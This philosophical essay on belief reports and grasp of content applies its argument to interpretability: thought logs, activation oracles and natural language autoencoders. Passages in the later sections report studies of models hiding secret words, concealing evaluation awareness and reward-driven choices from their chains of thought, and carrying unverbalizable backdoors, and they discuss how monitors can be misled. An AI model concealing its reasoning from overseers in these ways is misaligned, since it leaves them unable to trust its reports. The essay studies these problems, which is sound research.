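### Is there a way of thinking that guarantees grasp?

Frege's theory allows a name and a that-clause to refer to the same thought but present it differently. Frege held that words in a that-clause refer to their usual senses, so the whole clause refers to a thought. The clause must then have a sense of its own, which is a way of thinking of that thought. The name "Alpha" could present the same thought in a different way, so Zoltán might know that Galileo believed Alpha without knowing that Galileo believed that the earth moves. Felappi considers this the easiest reply for a propositionalist, and she notes that Ludwig admits to having no knockdown argument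 against it.

But the Fregean needs more than a difference in sense. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" differ in sense, and someone can use either name while knowing next to nothing about Venus. The that-clause needs a sense that rules out this sort of ignorance.

Saul Kripke calls a sense "revelatory" if someone can work out from the sense alone what it presents. Anyone who understands "four" knows which number it is, but a person can understand "the number of moons of Jupiter that Galileo discovered" without knowing which number that is. If that-clauses have revelatory senses, Schiffer's principle follows, because knowing that Galileo believed that the earth moves would involve thinking of the proposition in a way that reveals it. Nathan Salmon defends a related view, on which a that-clause brings with it a way of thinking of the proposition that amounts to acquaintance with it. Acquaintance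 is Russell's word for knowing a thing directly instead of by description.

Ludwig objects that this gives the words in the clause no role. If the revelatory way of thinking is simply the sense that the that-clause has as a referring term, it should be possible to give "Alpha" the same sense. Anyone who had mastered the name would then grasp the proposition on hearing "Galileo believed Alpha", even if she had never come across the words "the earth" and "moves". Their appearance in the original report would be an accident of spelling, like the appearance of "cat" in "concatenation". Yet people find out what Galileo believed by understanding those words, and a learner of English who doesn't know "moves" has to look it up first.

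A Fregean can reply that the sense of the clause is made up of the senses of its words. If so, nobody can grasp it without understanding those words, and "Alpha" can't acquire it just because somebody decides that it should. This seems to me the best Fregean reply, and it does give the words a role.

It also changes the explanation of Schiffer's principle. The hearer now grasps the proposition because she understands "the earth moves", and she would have understood that sentence whatever the clause referred to. The appeal to acquaintance has the same problem. If Salmon's special way of thinking comes from understanding the sentence after "that", a sententialist can answer, as Felappi does, that hearers on a sententialist account understand the same sentence and so become acquainted with the same content.

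More recent theories of propositions don't remove the difficulty. King takes the proposition that the earth moves to be a certain fact about language. People can refer to a fact without knowing what it is, for instance as "the fact that upset Cardinal Bellarmine". Zoltán can likewise refer to King's fact through the English sentence.

Soames and Hanks can say more, because they have a definite account of what grasp is. On their account, to entertain the proposition that the earth moves is to perform the act of predicating moving of the earth. Zoltán can refer to this act without performing it, much as a spectator can refer to a skating jump that she couldn't do herself. But Soames or Hanks might add that a that-clause refers to the act by getting the hearer to perform it, as when a dance teacher says "Do this" and takes a step. Understanding what the clause refers to would then involve grasping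 the proposition. Even so, only a hearer who understands "the earth moves" will perform the right act on hearing it.

### Two replies that both sides can use

Ludwig leaves two ways to deal with Zoltán, and each is open to propositionalists and sententialists alike.

One option is to let the truth of a report depend on the expressions in it as well as on what they refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of Quine's that works this way: "Giorgione was so-called because of his size." The painter was also named Barbarelli, but "Barbarelli was so-called because of his size" is false. "Giorgione" refers to the painter in the ordinary way, but the substitution fails because "so-called" also refers to the name itself.

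Reports of knowledge might be sensitive to expressions in a similar way. Suppose that Zoltán has a sister, Ilona, who also speaks only Hungarian, and that someone tells her, "Galilei azt hitte, hogy a Föld mozog," the ordinary Hungarian for "Galileo believed that the earth moves". Ilona understands the final clause, just as an English speaker understands "the earth moves". One could hold that "Ilona knows that Galileo believed that the earth moves" is true partly because she understands that clause, and that the same report about Zoltán is false because he doesn't. Higginbotham denies that the two reports about Galileo match in content, which looks like a version of this reply, since the reports differ mainly in whether the sentence appears in a clause or in quotation marks.

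The other way is to say that Zoltán does know that Galileo believed that the earth moves, and that Schiffer's principle is false. On this view, it sounds wrong to say that Zoltán knows this because of an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without strictly stating it. People who know what others believe have usually learned it in words they understand, so describing Zoltán this way suggests that he grasps the content, even though the description can be true if he doesn't.

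Speakers can usually cancel an implicature. One can say "John is sober today, and in fact he never drinks" without contradiction. But "Zoltán knows that Galileo believed that the earth moves, but he has no idea what Galileo believed" sounds like a contradiction. This counts against the implicature reply, though not conclusively, because people's sense of what is contradictory can be wrong, and naive Russellians already ask us to accept some strange-sounding reports. The man at the lecture, by contrast, can naturally say that he knows the physicists tested Bell's inequalities but doesn't know what those are. We would expect both results if knowing about someone's remark or belief requires some understanding of its content, but partial understanding is often enough.

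### How much understanding is enough?

Felappi defends sententialism differently. She concedes that, for a wholehearted sententialist, Zoltán knows the truth the English report states. But she regards the case as exotic. English speakers can quote a foreign sentence but can't put one in a that-clause, as in the ungrammatical "Galileo believed that la terra si muove." As in her reply to Church, she relies on the fact that people can't help understanding words they know, so the hearer of a belief report grasps the content even if the report refers only to a sentence.

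This explains why the problem rarely comes up in conversation. Felappi recognises that this explanation won't satisfy propositionalists, who can insist that even an exotic counterexample counts. So she adds a case that is meant to be just as awkward for them.

Mary knows nothing about particle physics. At a lecture, she hears Professor Higgs say that the Standard Model, the main theory of particles and forces, rests on the existence of Higgs's boson. She thinks he is sincere. It seems true that Mary thinks Higgs believes that the Standard Model rests on the existence of Higgs's boson. Does she grasp the proposition she thinks he believes?

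Some philosophers would say that Mary does grasp the proposition. According to consumerism, a view Felappi takes from David Kaplan, speakers can grasp a proposition vicariously, through words that their language supplies. But Felappi sees no good reason why Mary's borrowed words should give her a grasp of the proposition if Zoltán's borrowed sentence does not. If propositionalists reject consumerism, they have to explain why the report about Mary seems true even though she doesn't grasp the proposition. They might say that she only has a thought about Higgs's words. But suppose Mary then studies physics for years and becomes an expert. Felappi finds only arbitrary answers to the question of when Mary exchanged her thought about words for a thought about particles. Felappi thinks it more natural to say that Mary had one thought all along and came to understand it better.

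Propositionalists can escape this dilemma, because many real changes have no exact date. A child, for example, doesn't become an adult on a particular day. Propositionalists can also point to a difference between Mary and Zoltán. Mary knows that Higgs thinks a theory depends on something existing, so she can infer that he would expect the theory to be in trouble if that thing turned out not to exist. Zoltán can't draw any such inference from "the earth moves". A propositionalist could therefore say that grasp comes in degrees, and that Mary has enough of it while Zoltán has none. This position is sensible, but it measures grasp by how much of the sentence a person understands, and a sententialist can do the same.

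### What the embedded sentence contributes

Ludwig concludes that belief reports inform us about what people believe because we understand the embedded sentence, not because the clause refers to a proposition. The case of Zoltán and Ilona provides some support for this. According to propositionalists, both can know that Galileo stood in the belief relation to the same proposition, so the reference of the that-clause doesn't explain why only Ilona knows what he believed. They differ in that Ilona understands a sentence with the right content.

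Reference to a sentence also fails to distinguish Zoltán from his sister Ilona in the right way. Zoltán knows about the English sentence "the earth moves", while Ilona may never have come across it. If knowing what the English report states required knowing about that sentence, Zoltán would be closer than Ilona to knowing what the report states.

Brian Loar raised a similar difficulty for Davidson. On Davidson's account, the inner "that" in "Laplace said that Galileo said that the earth moves" refers to an English utterance, but Laplace never referred to any such utterance. Lepore and Loewer answer with an example. Barbarella points at a Saab 900 and says that she wants a car like that. Arabella can report this correctly while pointing at a different Saab 900, because both cars serve to convey the same wish. Likewise, Laplace and the person reporting him may refer to different utterances,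 provided that each conveys the same thing to people who understand it. On this view, Ilona needs a sentence that conveys to her what "the earth moves" conveys to an English speaker, but it can be a different sentence.

Prior's view leads to a similar result more directly. If the that-clause refers to nothing, and "believed that" takes a sentence as "it is not the case that" does, then one has to understand that sentence to understand the whole report, just as one has to understand "the earth moves" to understand "It is not the case that the earth moves". Zoltán's information about an English sentence or a proposition is then different from the information in the belief report.

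The parallel between the two theories removes one reason for preferring propositions, but it doesn't show that sententialism is true. How much this matters depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Schiffer calls the face-value theory the default, to be accepted unless someone defeats it. If he is right, we should keep propositionalism when neither side has the better argument. *Propositional Attitude Predicates and ‘That’-Clauses* replies that a long history doesn't make the theory true, and that we must also defeat its rivals before rejecting them.

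Ludwig also doubts whether propositions should keep a significant role in theories of thought and language. His argument gives this doubt less support, because propositions might fail to explain how reports inform us and still be useful for other purposes, such as making sense of "Galileo believed something that no one could put into words". A more general case against propositions would need other grounds. *Objects of Thought* (2016) considers one, arguing that propositions exist only if there are conditions that determine when one proposition is the same as another.

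His conclusion also applies only to what people learn from reports. Suppose an assistant watches Galileo build a model of the planets, set the earth going round the sun and correct his predictions to match. The assistant might come to know that Galileo believed that the earth moves without hearing anyone say so. He has to grasp what Galileo believed, but he didn't grasp it by understanding a clause in a report. Understanding an embedded sentence is one way to grasp what another person believes, and there may be others that involve no sentence.

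### The reporter, the knower and the believer

These cases can involve three people, and Schiffer's principle doesn't apply to all of them. In "Zoltán knows that Galileo believed that the earth moves", the three are the reporter, who utters the sentence; Zoltán, whom the reporter describes as knowing about the belief; and Galileo, who has it.

The principle applies to Zoltán. What he would have to know is partly about Galileo's belief, so he needs to understand what that belief is. François Recanati, whom Felappi quotes, holds a similar principle about thoughts in general: to think that John believes grass is green, one must also have in mind the thought that grass is green.

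The reporter doesn't have to understand the clause for her report to be true. The man who repeated the remark about Bell's inequalities was right about what the physicist said, and would have been even if he had understood less of it. But people who assert something usually present themselves as knowing it. If the reporter claims to know that Galileo believed that the earth moves, she is in Zoltán's position as well as her own, which is why the principle applies to her.

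The principle implies nothing about what Galileo had to understand. He didn't need to know any English, or to know that anyone would ever report his belief. Philosophers disagree about whether he had to grasp the proposition in order to believe it. Followers of Frege hold that believing a thought involves grasping it, while sententialists require only that his state match the reporter's sentence in content. We can't settle this disagreement by appealing to Zoltán's ignorance, because Galileo's state is the same whether or not Zoltán understands English.

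Even if people must understand the sentence "the earth moves", or one like it, to know about Galileo's belief, it therefore doesn't follow that Galileo had such a sentence in mind. The same is true of language models. A biochemist who reports that a model believes a certain protein is a kinase understands the report far better than a journalist who doesn't know what a kinase is, but the biochemist's understanding is no evidence that the model understands the word.

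## What does an interpretability report claim when it states a sentence?

Interpretability researchers usually state their findings in sentences. After studying a model's activations, a researcher might write, "The model believes that the user is a child," which is an ordinary belief report. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for interpreting an AI system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes such as belief.

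### The thought log

Chalmers proposes a goal for this work, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would take in the facts about another system's computation, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running record of the other system's propositional attitudes. For a neural network, the computational facts would include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

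His example is a simple log for a chess program. The log first records the program's goal of winning the game. It then records the judgement that the program will win if it moves its queen to f8, held with a credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.8. The last two entries are the goal of making this move and the move itself.

No log could include all of a system's attitudes, because a system that believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements that are active at the time, the most significant attitudes, or those that answer a particular query. He would also like logs to record a system's reasons, for example by linking the judgement about the queen to the goal it supports. He expects the work to take decades.

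### Lewis's form for an entry

Chalmers turns to David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) for the form of an entry. Lewis imagined trying to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, starting only from facts about Karl as a physical system. Lewis was replying to Davidson, who had allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Chalmers's version starts from facts about computation.

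Lewis's form, as Chalmers quotes it, has places for an attitude, a degree, a time, a context and a sentence. Filled in for the chess program, it might read:

At move 30, the program believes, to degree 0.8, the proposition that "If I move Qf8, I will win" expresses in this context.

In this context, "I" refers to the program, not the person reading the log. The sentence can be in our language or Karl's, because Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs expressed in both.

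Lewis's wording is propositionalist. Let *S* be the sentence about the queen, *c* the context, *m* the program and *t* the time. On the propositionalist reading, the entry is true if and only if

$$B_{0.8}(m,p,t)$$

where *p* is the proposition that *S* expresses in *c*, and *B* with the subscript 0.8 is the relation of believing to that degree. A sententialist can replace the proposition with a match between the sentence and a state:

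$$\exists s\,[\,B_{0.8}(s,m,t) \wedge I(S,c,s)\,]$$

This means that the program is in some belief state *s* of degree 0.8 at *t*, and that *S*, as understood in *c*, indicates the content of *s*.

Neither reading requires the program to contain a sentence, and the same facts would usually make the entry true on both. The entry is false on both if the program's credence is really 0.6, or if the program was only supposing that it would make the move, as chess programs do with thousands of moves they never play.

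The readings differ on how closely the sentence has to match the program's state. Perhaps the program has no representation of itself, and its state is closer to "White wins after Qf8". A sententialist can say that the sentence with "I" matches this state well enough for a chess coach but not for a researcher studying self-awareness. A propositionalist has to say whether the two sentences express different propositions in this context and, if so, which one the program believes.

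### The auditor and label 4,117

Suppose a company labels its model's states with sentences from a numbered list. It sends an outside auditor a log of the model's beliefs but withholds the list as a trade secret. According to one entry, the model had a belief with the same content as label 4,117. The entry is true, and label 4,117 reads "The user is under eighteen".

The auditor knows that the model's state matches the label in content, but like Zoltán with his English sentence, she doesn't know what the model believes. She can't check whether the belief is true, because she doesn't know whether to look up the user's age or the weather. If the model then recommends a whisky, she has no reason to object. The company wouldn't help her by writing "the proposition with label 4,117" instead.

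She might still notice that the label tends to appear just before the model refuses requests about alcohol, and use it to predict refusals. If she can intervene on the model, she might even cause them. With enough patterns like this, she could guess that the label means "The user is under eighteen", though "The user is at school" might fit nearly as well. She may come to understand the entry gradually, but she could be very good at predicting refusals before she understood it at all.

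Real interpretability tools can leave researchers in a similar position. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes a model's activations using a few units at a time from a very large set. Chalmers discusses one with 34 million units, of which just under half seemed interpretable. Each unit is at first little more than a number, and a person or another model has to study what activates it before anyone can name it.

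### When the reader is another model

The company might replace the auditor with an AI monitor that reads the model's activations and prints "4,117" at the right moments. This monitor could be perfectly accurate without knowing anything about the model's beliefs, just as a smoke alarm can detect a fire without knowing what fire is. Printing "The user is under eighteen" instead would help people who read the output, but if the monitor had only swapped one string for another, it wouldn't know any more than before.

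We could more plausibly say that the monitor knows what the model believes if the monitor could use the sentence as a well-informed auditor would. For example, it should conclude that the model is mistaken about the user's age if she mentions her grandchildren, and it should raise an alarm if the model recommends a whisky. Readers who think that only beings with minds can know anything may take "know" as shorthand for these abilities.

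The monitor also has to get its report from the model's state. A monitor that used only the conversation could report what a sensible model would believe about the user, and the report would often be right. It would be wrong when the model had misjudged her age, which is when an auditor most needs the report.

### Decoders that answer in English

Several recent methods train a language model to describe activations in English. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains this decoder on examples that each combine an activation, a question and an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the activation comes from a model processing a "control prompt", which is written to give the model a known attribute. For instance, the prompt might tell a chatbot to talk like a pirate. The question could then be about the chatbot's tone, and the decoder has to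 work out the answer from the activations.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, which they call oracles, on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and the task of predicting the words before or after the point where the activations come from. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of twenty models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

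An oracle can recover the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for untrained decoders to about 14 per cent for the open models, and was 35 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. A name doesn't reveal a person's favourite food, so the oracles must have read some of this information from the activations.

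It is less clear that they read beliefs. The open models got over 80 per cent of these facts right on open-ended questions, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. An entry such as "The model believes that Maria Silva's favourite food is pizza" might be true only if we don't expect a belief to persist when the form of the question changes.

Researchers have since changed the training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions, and training it on text that the model itself wrote. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of a model. A quarter of the oracle's training consists of predicting the model's own responses and reasoning steps, which should connect the oracle's answers more closely to what the model will do.

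*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An answer such as "The model is processing a request" may be true, but it gives an auditor almost no information. Karvonen and colleagues also found that their oracles often answered even when their confidence was low.

The form of the question can add to the difficulty. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to find out whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment (real use). The experimenters measured how strongly the oracle favoured one of these two words, and asked the question in both orders in case the order affected the answer. But an oracle is likely to favour one word at least slightly even if the model has no belief on the matter, so the score can't establish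 that a log entry about such a belief is true.

### Good enough to rebuild the state

Unlike LatentQA, natural language autoencoders don't need examples with known correct answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers can't directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate, so they check whether the activation can be rebuilt from it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The other, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and produces a new activation *AR(z)*. Training reduces the average value of

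$$\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Nothing in this formula requires *z* to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised it for drifting too far from that style. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

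The explanations have some connection with what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to replace the rabbit's details with a mouse's, rebuilt an activation from each version, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between the two. The model changed its rhyme as they intended about half the time.

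Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation only requires a sentence that identifies it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how a model might get from Dallas to Texas when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score them equally. Similarly, an explanation might identify an activation by the apologetic words that go with it, then add a false account of what the model is doing. If the addition hardly changes the rebuilt activation, training will hardly penalise it.

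An explanation of this kind would work like label 4,117, but in fluent English. The auditor knew that she didn't understand the label, whereas someone who reads a fluent explanation may think they know what the model believes when they have learned only which state it is in.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how specific the explanations are by using the reconstructor to rank them. The reconstructor ranked an activation's own explanation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim falsified, it ranked the original higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. There were only 35 of these comparisons and the standard error was 6.7 points, so the difference from chance may be noise. The experiment also counted the original explanations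 as true, although they can contain errors.

Truth seems to make some difference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. But the verbalizers made false claims at about the same rate throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the checkable claims more accurate by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the explanations became vague.

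All these checks concern claims about the text the model was processing, which anyone can compare with that text, but a log entry is about the model's attitude, and there is nothing comparable to check it against. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that implied a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When they edited an explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and pushed the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. The log entry could then be false even if the explanation described the state's content perfectly, because the state would not be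 a belief.

Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it was given explanations of its own activations than when it was given the essays. The activations therefore contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. If it could use this information to predict a writer's next word but not to answer a question about her, it isn't obvious that the model believed anything about her native language.

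### Contents that no sentence expresses

Lewis's form allows only sentences of our language or the subject's. Chalmers thinks we should also allow propositions that neither language can express, and that we may need new notation for them. For example, if a model that designs drugs sorts molecules by a property chemists have never noticed, English may have no sentence that gives the content of its judgement about a particular molecule.

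In a different case, a sentence exists but the decoder can't produce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off. A model may be unable to put its trigger into words, even though English could describe it and other techniques can detect it.

Chalmers's broader response is to generalise the notion of a propositional attitude beyond ordinary beliefs and desires. For example, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. The content of a generalised attitude doesn't have to be structured like a sentence either. We could use a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds to specify the content of a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, and a mathematical description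 of the colour to specify part of what someone sees when she looks at a red ball.

A probe that reads a latitude and longitude from a model's activations expresses content in numbers, and anyone who understands coordinates can find the place on a map. But new notation only helps people who can use it. If researchers call the unknown property of molecules "Q", a reader learns no more from the entry "This molecule is Q" than the auditor learned from label 4,117. The reader would have to learn which molecules are Q and what follows from being Q, much as chemistry students learn what an acid is. She could do this without translating "Q" into words she already knew.

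A drawback of generalizing the attitudes is that we learn less about a system from an entry that could also apply to a thermostat. Chalmers accepts that it will take work to define the conditions for each attitude and to say what it explains.

### The model's own account

Many language models write out a chain of thought, which is text they produce before answering. Chalmers calls it "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences, and at best it could serve as a kind of thought log. In Lewis's terms, it gives the content in the language of Karl, here the model, which is usually our language too. The chain of thought is also part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it produces later ones.

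Turning this text into log entries would still take some interpretation. "Let *x* be 3" expresses a supposition and "The user wants a short answer" probably expresses a belief, but the text doesn't usually name the attitude. Chalmers also warns that a chain of thought may leave out important attitudes or misstate the reasons for an answer. He sees even less reason to expect a chain of thought to reflect a system's internal states if the system doesn't use it in its reasoning.

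Šekrst and Geld review experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers put a misleading hint in the prompt. Models sometimes acted on the hint without mentioning it in their chains of thought. In other experiments, researchers cut a chain short or inserted errors, and the answer often stayed the same. Training rewards a model for reaching the right answer, and a model can do that without accurately reporting how it did so.

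The odd-number experiment is a more recent example. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the instructions about rewards and almost always gave an even one with them, but it never mentioned the reward. This evidence comes from the model's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on a decoder. The effect was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

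Decoder results suggest that models also leave thoughts about being tested out of their responses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any of the 50 explanations mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses were aware by this measure. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its own text. The measure fell when the researchers made the test questions more realistic. This would happen if the decoded state were a belief about being tested, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it would also happen if the state only represented how artificial the prompt looked.

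The reasons for an answer, which Chalmers also wanted to log, may be even harder to recover. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, except in the last question, where they marked a wrong one. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. They then tested whether the explanations of its activations revealed that the mark had misled it. The explanations got better at this early in training and then stopped improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

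A model's chain of thought sometimes contradicts its final answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a problem for which Opus 4.6 kept getting 24 in its working but giving 48 as its answer. A log of the model's beliefs would record that the answer is 24 if it were based on the chain of thought, and 48 if it were based on the final answers. If the model had no stable belief about the answer, both entries would be false.

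## Does belief require sentence-like internal states?

We can't infer the format of a believer's states from the grammar of a belief report, but we might be able to infer it from the nature of belief. Perhaps only a state structured like a sentence can do what a belief does. If so, a system without such states has no beliefs, and every attribution of belief in its thought log is mistaken. Several arguments for this requirement come from Fodor's defence of an inner language of thought, although he offered them mainly as explanations of human thinking.

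### How can a content cause anything?

Suppose a commuter believes that her train will be late if there is snow in the mountains. She sees snow on a webcam, concludes that the train will be late and makes another coffee. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) uses a similar example to illustrate how people ordinarily think about belief. They suppose that a belief has its effects because of its content. This is puzzling because neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, and being about snow is not a signal of either kind.

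Fodor's answer came from computers. A program can derive "B" from "If A, then B" and "A" by responding only to the shapes and order of the symbols. "B" is true whenever the other two are, even though the program never uses their meanings. If the commuter's beliefs are inner sentences, her brain could work the same way, and her thoughts about snow would lead to sensible thoughts about trains.

Inner sentences would also explain why belief reports make such fine distinctions. The Babylonian astronomer could believe that Hesperus shines in the evening without believing that Phosphorus does, although both are Venus. Fodor could say that the astronomer had stored the inner sentence for the first belief but not the one for the second.

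A computer can process symbols in ways that respect their meaning because the symbols' physical features line up with their contents. Representations other than sentences can meet this condition too. In a brass orrery, each gear responds to the teeth of the next, and the device predicts where Mars will appear because its parts move as the planets do. A mental model that worked the same way could have guided Galileo's predictions just as well as inner sentences could.

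Fine distinctions between beliefs don't require sentences either. An astronomer with a mental map of the sky might have one marker for the evening star and another for the morning star without realising that both stand for the same planet. Some distinctions also come from the person reporting the belief, like the "I" in Bob Smith's report about Alice, so there is no reason to expect a matching word in the believer's head.

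Fodor's argument is more convincing for the commuter's first belief, because that belief contains an "if", which is hard to put on a map. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the language of thought in *The best game in town* (2023), but they allow that a system could attach logical symbols to whole maps. So a believer might need something sentence-like for beliefs that involve "if", "not" or "or", and still have simpler beliefs in other formats.

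### John loves Mary

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are inner sentences because this would explain what they called the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist who has memorised "The dog bit the man" from a phrase book may not know how to say that the man bit the dog, but people's thoughts don't seem to be unrelated in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts, so whoever can build one can build the other.

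An earlier argument by Fodor relied on the claim that people could in principle think infinitely many thoughts, which no one can demonstrate in a finite lifetime. The systematicity argument relies only on pairs of ordinary thoughts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to explain thinking with neural networks. If a network has no states with recombinable parts, it may still represent both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John. But someone could just as easily build a network that represents only one of them, so the network doesn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. If the network does have such parts and works by rearranging them, then according to Fodor and Pylyshyn it is just a symbol-processing system built from artificial neurons, and studying it explains no more about thinking than studying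 a laptop's wiring explains about the spreadsheet running on it.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can have structured states without containing the parts as separate pieces. His method, the tensor product, multiplies a vector for each thing by a vector for its role and adds up the results. In a very small example, let John be the number 5 and Mary the number 3. Let the role of lover be the pair (1, 1) and the role of beloved be (1, −1). "John loves Mary" then becomes

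$$5 \times (1,1) + 3 \times (1,-1) = (8,2)$$

Adding the two numbers in (8, 2) and halving the sum gives the lover, 5, or John. Subtracting the second number from the first and halving the difference gives the beloved, 3, or Mary. The same encoding turns "Mary loves John" into (8, −2), so a network that can represent one can represent the other. But the pair (8, 2) contains neither 5 nor 3, unlike the sentence "John loves Mary", which contains both names. The network can swap the lover and the beloved by changing the sign of the second number, without first working out who they are.

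Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate a system built from parts, because the original parts don't keep their identity in the combination. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers distinguishes the hypothesis that mental representations have structure from the stronger hypothesis that thinking is symbolic computation, and he opposes only the stronger one. Smolensky's networks fit the weaker hypothesis. Defenders of the stronger one doubt that structure could have any effect unless the system computes with the structured symbols. The change of sign suggests that it could, because the structure of (8, 2) determines what the operation does even though the operation never separates John from Mary.

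Millière and Buckner describe mixed evidence on whether language models recombine familiar words and structures as systematically as the argument requires. But a system could be unsystematic and still have beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out that Fodor himself regarded systematicity as a contingent feature of thought. It therefore supports inner sentences only insofar as they explain it well.

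Gareth Evans held that someone who thinks that John is happy must be able to think the same of anyone else she can think about, because otherwise she doesn't have the concept of being happy. This requirement would apply to every thinker whose thoughts are made up of concepts. But Evans was describing abilities, and he didn't take them to require inner symbols. The requirement also looks too strict for simple believers. A dog that sees its owner feed the cat and waits nearby for leftovers may be quite unable to think that the cat feeds the owner. Someone who agrees with Evans could say that the dog's belief has a cruder content than "the owner feeds the cat" without denying that the dog has a belief.

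### Losing one belief at a time

Ramsey and colleagues argued for a different requirement. They claimed that people ordinarily assume that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have contents and cause other beliefs and behaviour. They called these assumptions propositional modularity.

A belief is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it more or less on its own, and if it can contribute to a particular inference or action while the person's other beliefs do not. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler claims that he stayed at the village hotel and returned by the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and either fact shows that the butler is lying. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, people assume there is a fact about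 whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small neural network, Network A, to show how memory might work without discrete beliefs. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as patterns over the input units, and trained the network to give an output above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

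Each weight in Network A affects the answers to many questions, and each answer depends on many weights, so no single part of the network stores the information that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its information about dogs' fur when answering a question about cats' paws.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, in the same way as Network A but with one more proposition. In a semantic network, a model of memory made of labelled nodes and links, the new proposition would add a node and its links without changing the rest. But Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues found no common feature that a network theorist could use to pick out all the networks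 that store it.

They concluded that if networks like these correctly describe human memory, and not merely the machinery underneath it, then there are no beliefs. They compared beliefs to caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat consisted of, which turned out not to exist. They didn't claim that human memory does work this way, and they expected some readers to take the absurdity of the conclusion as evidence against such networks as models of memory.

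The comparison of the two networks is weaker than it looks because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an existing network learns one more proposition. Two networks trained on exactly the same propositions often differ throughout if they start from different random weights. Removing one memory from a single network would be a closer parallel to Henry's case. Meng and colleagues attempted roughly this when they edited a language model to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower.

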